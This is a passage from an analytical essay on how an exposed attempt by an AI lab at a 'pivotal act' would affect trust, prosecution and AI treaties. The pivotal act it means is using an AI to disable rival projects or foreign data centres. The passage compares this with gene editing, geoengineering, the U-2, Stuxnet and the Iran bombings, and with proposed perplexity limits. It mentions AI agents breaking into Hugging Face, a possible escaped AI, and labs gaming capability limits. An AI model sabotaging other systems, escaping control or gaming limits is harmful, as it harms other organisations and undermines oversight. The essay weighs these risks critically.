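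Officials might also prefer to keep a captured system running. An AI that had nearly disabled every rival project would be extremely valuable to a military, and a government that took it over might continue the work in secret. Other countries would then have to fear a state with that capability instead of just a lab. For people who want to end the race to build AGI, this could be worse than a crackdown that destroyed the system.

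### Gene-edited babies

Scientists in other fields have provoked governments by acting without broad consent. In November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. He had worked largely in secret. More than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned the experiment within about a day. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally. The court gave two colleagues lighter sentences and found that the three had forged ethical review documents.

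China then tightened the rules for everyone. Its guidelines had discouraged such experiments since 2003 but had little force. Since 2021, implanting a gene-edited human embryo has been a crime there, punishable by up to seven years in prison in the worst cases. Many scientists had wanted clearer limits. In 2019 a group that included two pioneers of CRISPR, the gene-editing method He Jiankui had used, called for a worldwide moratorium on making gene-edited babies, but governments did not adopt one.

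Gene editing survived fairly well as a field. Editing a patient's cells is very different from editing an embryo, because the patient's children don't inherit the change, and regulators treated the two separately. In late 2023, Britain and the United States approved the first CRISPR treatment, for sickle cell disease.

He Jiankui's crime was easier to contain than a pivotal act would be. He had harmed or endangered a few identifiable people in one country, and that country's government could punish him without frightening anybody abroad. Other scientists could also say exactly which step he should not have taken.

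### The Alameda cloud experiment

A much milder experiment met a different reaction in California. In April 2024, researchers from the University of Washington began spraying sea salt particles from the deck of an old aircraft carrier, now a museum, in the city of Alameda. They were studying a spray that might one day cool the planet by making clouds over the ocean reflect more sunlight. The test was too small to change the weather. City officials, who said they had not known about it beforehand, ordered the researchers to stop. Consultants hired by the city found no measurable health risk to people nearby, but in June the city council voted unanimously not to let the experiment resume.

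Several states have banned geoengineering, meaning deliberate large-scale changes to the climate. The dates don't support blaming the Alameda test for the first ban. Tennessee's legislature passed its bill on April 1, 2024, a day before the first spraying in Alameda. Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. Many supporters of these bills were worried about "chemtrails", a conspiracy theory that aircraft secretly spray the public with chemicals. The Alameda test may have given them another example to cite, but their campaign began before it.

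Mexico is a better example of one geoengineering project provoking a wider ban. In 2022 Luke Iseman, an American entrepreneur, released two balloons there without asking the government for permission. They carried a little sulphur dioxide, a gas that can reflect sunlight high in the atmosphere, but nobody measured whether they released it at the right height. In January 2023 Mexico announced that it would prohibit solar geoengineering experiments, and gave the launches as a reason. An almost harmless act was enough to turn a government against other people's research, including research by people who would have asked for permission.

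### Who would bear the cost

These cases differ in how much the government wanted what the field was producing. China wanted a strong biotechnology industry, so it had a reason to punish He and prohibit one kind of experiment while leaving the rest alone. Tennessee and Mexico had no geoengineering industry to protect, so they could ban all of it and lose almost nothing. The US government's interest in AI is much closer to China's interest in biotechnology. It was still discussing Mythos with Anthropic weeks after calling the company a national security risk. A general ban on advanced AI therefore seems unlikely, even after a failed pivotal act. The government would probably prosecute the people responsible, take or shut down their systems, and give their contracts to others.

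Campaign groups and small research institutes have less protection than the leading companies, because they make nothing the government needs. An official who blamed them for the attack could stop meeting them or cut their funding without losing any military capability. A crackdown might therefore leave the leading companies mostly intact while badly damaging their critics.

An attack could also lead to rules that safety advocates have long wanted, such as outside inspection of labs or a legal way to halt a dangerous training run. This would be more likely if the proposals were ready and had support beyond the groups under suspicion. In He's case, scientists already broadly agreed on where the line should be, and lawmakers could make it a crime to break an existing guideline.

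But the Pentagon dispute shows that officials can draw a very different lesson. In January 2026, while negotiations with Anthropic continued, Hegseth ordered that every new military contract for AI must allow "any lawful use", which makes it harder for any supplier to keep the kind of limits Anthropic wanted. After a failed pivotal act, one official might conclude that labs need independent inspectors, and another that labs must never again put their own principles into an AI that the government uses. Safety advocates would want the first official to win, but if the attackers had been their friends or former colleagues, they might have to leave most of the arguing to other people.

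## Whether treaties and other cooperation would be closed off

When Critch wrote about pivotal acts in 2022, the leading labs and their governments had cooperated very little on controlling the pace of AI, so an exposed plan could not have ruined much. By the end of 2026 there was more to lose, because labs were asking for limits and the United States and China were discussing the risks of AI, though no agreement yet limited what anyone could build. In the earlier calculation, this progress would raise *c*, the chance that cooperation works if trust stays intact.

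An exposed plan would threaten these efforts to different degrees. Some depend mainly on labs trusting each other, while others need a government to trust its own labs or a rival government.

### What there is to lose

On July 28, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signers included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down AI that automates AI research, but they did not ask any company to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*), and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum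 grows for safety slowdown*).

The signers thought that a lab slowing down alone would lose ground to its competitors. Experts told Nolan that the labs wanted neutral, government-backed checks to confirm that everyone was slowing down at the same time. With such checks, the labs would not need to trust each other much, but the government would have to believe that they were asking in good faith.

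Some people close to the White House already doubted Anthropic's motives for calling, on June 4, for a coordinated way to pause AI development. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) quotes several sceptics, including David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, who suggested that the company wanted government intervention to protect its own position. The Fudan analysis, written in Shanghai, is suspicious too, and points out that Anthropic had filed for its share sale three days before the call. If a lab's secret plan to disable its rivals came out, critics like these would have much better evidence that its calls for restraint were a way of winning.

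The petition also depends indirectly on trust between states. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "we can't pause" because China wouldn't, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

Bessent was nevertheless about to lead talks with China. The two countries had agreed in May to hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Chen (2026), in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, described the September meeting as their first official talks devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office. At a summit in Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to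 "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using it.

Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that the two countries needed "joint guardrails", but gave no details. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither side explained how this would work, as Udinmwen wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Unless they add a way to check compliance, each government will have to trust the other to keep the agreement.

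### Limits that labs might set for each other

Some people wanted the labs to start without waiting for the US or Chinese government. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the labs to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. On November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that labs agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that cheated.

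They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). Pachocki had published OpenAI's scores the week before. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes him as writing that this would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but that shared safety measures were urgent enough to outweigh the concern.

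The scores are hard to compare between labs because they depend on how each model divides text into pieces, called tokens. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) explained that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. In an invented example, two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total "surprise" of 91. The model that divides the passage into 130 tokens averages 0.70 per token, while the one that uses 182 averages 0.50 and so looks much more advanced without being any better. Pachocki expected important new abilities to appear at about 0.68–0.70 on OpenAI's scale, so a gap like this could matter a great deal.

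Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures "in kind" and offered to collaborate, but objected to using the measure alone as a limit. The measure leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models get rewards for doing tasks well. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability, to o3's 149. A limit based on prediction would therefore have stopped the weaker model first.

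Kaplan also thought labs could easily make their scores look worse without weakening their models. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) gave a comic example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A lab could presumably build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text badly and might stay within the limit. They still thought the proposal would be good, though less good than other ways of pacing AI.

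Common limits depend heavily on trust between labs. Kaplan and Pachocki each published figures that the other could not easily check. If one of their companies turned out to have a secret project for disabling competitors, the other would have little reason to believe its next figures.

### Good faith or inspection

In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd gives a theory of why this kind of trust matters. Kydd defines trusting a rival as believing that it would rather return cooperation than exploit it. In his theory, as in the spillover model described earlier, even a peaceful country will cooperate only if its trust is above some threshold.

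Kydd thinks rivals can reassure each other by making sacrifices that a peaceful country would be willing to make but an exploiter would not. His main example is the end of the Cold War. Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in a 1987 treaty to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the Americans, withdrew Soviet troops from Afghanistan, and let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall. Western leaders who had dismissed Soviet speeches about peace gradually changed their minds.

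The exchange between Pachocki and Kaplan looks like a small example of this. It is fairly weak reassurance, because a lab that meant to exploit its rivals might also publish figures showing how fast it was improving. An exposed attempt at a pivotal act would be strong evidence that a lab did not want to cooperate, because a lab that did would be very unlikely to make one. The lab would then need much larger gestures to regain its rivals' trust.

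The other view is that countries make treaties because they distrust each other. Two countries that trusted each other completely could announce their intentions. Rivals write detailed rules and send inspectors because they expect cheating, which is why Scher and colleagues put verification at the center of MIRI's draft agreement. If inspection works well enough, losing trust might not matter much.

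In the earlier model, a partner gains 1 from cooperation and loses 3 from a betrayal, so cooperation is worthwhile only when trust is above 75%. If inspectors catch 80% of betrayals early, and an early catch reduces the loss to 0.5, the average loss from a betrayal falls to 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1, and cooperation is worthwhile whenever trust is above 50%. The partner could then go back to working with the uninvolved lab, in which its trust had fallen to 63.6%.

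Inspection doesn't remove the need for trust entirely. Even if inspectors caught every betrayal, the threshold would fall only to 33%, because even a betrayal that is caught leaves the partner worse off. Trust in the lab that made the attempt might well be below that. But the model leaves out deterrence. A lab that expects to get caught may decide not to cheat, which would make it a safer partner whatever its motives.

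AI is also harder to inspect than missiles. According to the Fudan University analysis, companies can train models secretly in private data centres, and outsiders can hardly see improvements in algorithms. Models change within months, so a treaty might be out of date before anyone signed it. Inspectors could also count every chip in a building correctly and still not notice that the lab was training a system to break into other people's data centres.

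Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to bring in independent evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. They would monitor, among other things, how Anthropic divides its computing power between different kinds of work. This would give them a much better chance of noticing a hidden project than if they saw only finished models. But the access would be voluntary, and a lab planning a pivotal act could refuse to grant it.

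### The U-2 and the test ban

Exposed secret operations have sometimes damaged negotiations and sometimes hardly seemed to affect them. On May 1, 1960, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane deep inside their country. The US government claimed it was a weather plane that had strayed off course. Nikita Khrushchev then revealed that the Soviets had captured the pilot, Francis Gary Powers, alive, and President Eisenhower had to admit the truth.

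Two weeks later, both leaders went to Paris for a summit with Britain and France. Khrushchev demanded that Eisenhower condemn the flights, apologise and punish the people responsible. Eisenhower said the flights had stopped but would not apologise, and the summit collapsed.

This was bad timing for a treaty. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had been negotiating a ban on nuclear tests since 1958, and all three had stopped testing while they talked. By March 1960 they had narrowed their differences considerably. The talks in Geneva continued after Paris but made little progress, and in September 1961 the Soviet Union started testing again. The three countries did not sign a partial test ban until August 1963.

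Historians disagree about how much of this delay to blame on the U-2. Michael Beschloss, in *Mayday* (1986), treats the affair as a serious blow to relations that had been improving. Others think Khrushchev already expected to get nothing he wanted on Berlin and was glad of a reason to leave the summit. The negotiators in Geneva also disagreed about how many inspections to allow on Soviet territory, and they never settled this. The 1963 treaty avoided the problem by leaving underground tests legal and banning only tests in the air, under water or in space, which countries could detect from outside their rival's borders.

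So the case gives some support to both theories. The exposure probably made a treaty harder to reach for a while, and the treaty that eventually came needed hardly any good faith. But better spying also made later agreements possible. In August 1960 the Americans recovered their first film from a spy satellite, and in 1972 the two countries promised not to interfere with each other's means of monitoring the new limits on missiles. The satellites took much the same kind of pictures as the U-2, but by 1972 both governments had accepted them. A tool for watching foreign data centres might also come to be accepted, and it would be less provocative if the countries involved agreed to it from the beginning.

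### Stuxnet and the nuclear deal

The computer worm Stuxnet is closer to a forcible pivotal act, because it destroyed somebody else's equipment without killing anyone. Its makers designed it to damage the centrifuges that enriched uranium at Natanz in Iran, by changing their speed while the operators saw normal readings, and it probably destroyed about a thousand centrifuges. A security firm in Belarus found the worm in June 2010. In June 2012 *The New York Times* reported that the United States and Israel had made it, though neither government has officially admitted this.

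Iran kept negotiating. Its diplomats met those of the United States and five other powers in Moscow later that month, and American and Iranian officials met secretly in Oman in July. Iran and the six powers reached an interim deal in November 2013 and a full one in July 2015, which limited Iran's enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. President Obama said the deal was "built on verification" rather than trust. Inspectors could continuously monitor the enrichment sites and had a way to demand access to suspicious sites.

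This is good evidence that exposed sabotage need not end cooperation, even between governments that already disliked each other. But analysts give other reasons for the deal, including the damage from sanctions, the election of Hassan Rouhani as Iran's president in 2013, and American willingness to let Iran keep some enrichment. They also disagree about how much Stuxnet did. Some think it gained valuable time, while the researcher Ivanka Barzashka argued in 2013 that Iran's capacity to enrich uranium had grown anyway and that the attack might even have helped Iran by showing it where it was vulnerable. If she is right, Iran had less to forgive. A lab that disabled all of China's AI hardware would do much more harm, and China would find that harder to forgive.

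Iran also responded by expanding its own cyber forces, and American officials blamed it for an attack in August 2012 that wiped about 30,000 computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco. An exposed act can therefore help start an arms race even if the two sides later sign a treaty about something else.

In May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within its main limits. The inspectors could measure Iran's uranium, but they could not check whether a future American president would keep the deal, so Iran still had to place some trust in the United States.

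### Inspectors after the bombing of Iran

In June 2025 Israel and the United States openly attacked Iran's nuclear programme. Israel began bombing on June 13, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet again, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on June 22. On July 2 Iran's president put into effect a law suspending cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors then left the country.

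Iran's break with the IAEA was not quite complete. Some inspectors returned in August, and in September Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections. Inspectors visited several undamaged sites, but not the bombed ones. Then European governments brought back United Nations sanctions, the IAEA's board demanded information about Iran's enriched uranium, and in November Iran declared the Cairo agreement over. A year later the dispute had grown well beyond inspections. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) lists "the stalled war in Iran" among the subjects that Trump and Xi discussed in Washington.

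Iranian officials partly blamed the IAEA for the bombing, because its board had declared Iran in breach of its obligations the day before Israel attacked. Iran's critics reply that the country had been restricting inspectors since 2021, so the attack ended cooperation that was already poor. Both accounts could be partly true.

This case is the hardest of the three to reconcile with the view that verification can replace trust. Iran had declared the bombed sites, and inspectors had visited them. A country that lets inspectors in has to trust that nobody will choose targets using what the inspectors learn. AI treaties would probably require countries to disclose where their largest groups of chips are, and a government that had just seen a lab attack foreign data centres would have a good reason to leave some out.

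Three famous cases can't establish a general rule, but they suggest that negotiations can recover from an exposed act within several years, especially if leaders change or both sides still want something from a deal. A three-year delay may be tolerable in arms control, but in June 2026 Anthropic warned that AI might be able to design and train its own successors within two years. If Anthropic was right, a treaty delayed as long as the test ban would come too late.

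### Whether a government could disown its lab

Governments carried out all these acts and could later promise to behave differently. A private lab's act would be different because its government might have known nothing about it. Under international law, a state is generally not responsible for what a company does unless it directed or controlled the company, or later adopted the act as its own. If the lab were American, Chinese officials would still have to decide whether to believe the US government when it said it was not involved.

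Observers in China might reasonably doubt that a US AI company had acted without its government's backing. The Fudan University analysis notes that in May 2026 the US Department of Defense announced agreements with eight technology companies, including OpenAI and Google, to use their AI on classified military networks. An attack by one of those companies could easily look official. An attack by Anthropic might look less so, because it had spent most of the year fighting the government in court. But the Fudan analysis treats even that dispute as part of Anthropic's effort to look responsible, so observers in China may not believe in a conflict that seems obviously real to people in San Francisco.

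A much older case shows how hard it can be for a government to disown a private company's actions. In December 1895 Leander Starr Jameson, an official of the British South Africa Company, led about 500 armed men into the Transvaal, an independent Boer republic, to support an uprising that never happened. The British government condemned the raid, and a court sent Jameson to prison. A parliamentary committee cleared Joseph Chamberlain, the minister responsible for the colonies, but many Boers were sure he had been involved, and historians still argue about how much he knew. Britain and the Transvaal were at war by 1899. The raid was only one of the causes, but punishing its leader had not restored trust.

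Kydd's theory helps explain why. A government that had secretly ordered an attack might also be willing to prosecute the people who carried it out, so a trial doesn't prove much. The United States would be more convincing if it let Chinese experts examine the lab's records and watch technicians destroy the system that made the attack. This would be a great sacrifice for a government that wanted to keep the weapon. But it would be a sacrifice for an innocent government too, because the records might reveal valuable American technology, and officials might prefer to lose the treaty.

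The new incident channel could be useful in the first few hours after an attack, when China might not know whether it came from a lab, the American military or an escaped AI. An early warning from Washington would be some evidence of its innocence, particularly if it arrived before China had discovered the attack. This would only work if the two governments had already agreed to report attacks by private labs.

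### A treaty without the people who caused it

One could still argue that a frightening attempt would make a treaty more likely. Fear has helped cooperation before. Within ten months of the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed first to set up their hotline and then to the partial test ban. Much of the cooperation of 2026 also followed an alarming event. "Pacing the Frontier" appeared a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, thought rivalry might overshadow the dialogue between China and the United States, but saw the same incident as a reason they needed to keep talking.

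On this view, governments would learn from a failed attempt that a single lab could threaten everyone's computers, and would then write a treaty without consulting the lab. In the earlier calculation, cooperation would be more likely after exposure than before it, so even a failure would do some good. A lab that cared only about preventing extinction might accept its own disgrace for that benefit.

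However, the Hugging Face breach was an accident. When an AI escapes from a test, Chinese and American officials can both conclude that the technology is dangerous to them. If an American lab deliberately disabled Chinese hardware, Chinese officials would be likely to conclude instead that Americans are dangerous, and building a stronger AI first might be a sensible response. Bessent already thought that if China pulled ahead, "nothing else matters", and his Chinese counterparts could easily think the same about the United States.

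The missile crisis is also an imperfect precedent. Khrushchev and Kennedy had frightened each other, but they could also negotiate, and each had seen the other back away from war. A lab's leaders would not get a similar second chance, because they would probably be in prison or under investigation while two governments with new reasons for suspicion tried to work out what had happened.

Excluding them could also make the treaty worse. Kaplan's objections show that people who train the most advanced models know things about measuring them that a diplomat probably wouldn't. Governments could get advice on measurement from other labs or from academics, but the people with the most relevant knowledge might be former colleagues of those who made the attempt. Officials still angry about the attempt might not want to hear from them and settle for a simple limit that a company could easily evade.

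OpenAI was not excluded after its accident. It published what had happened, asked METR to investigate and paused some of its training. Within months its leaders were proposing limits for the whole industry, and a competitor was willing to discuss the details. The accident had frightened people but gave them no reason to think OpenAI wanted to attack anyone. A lab that wants governments to take the danger seriously can publish its own accidents and alarming test results and still take part in the talks.
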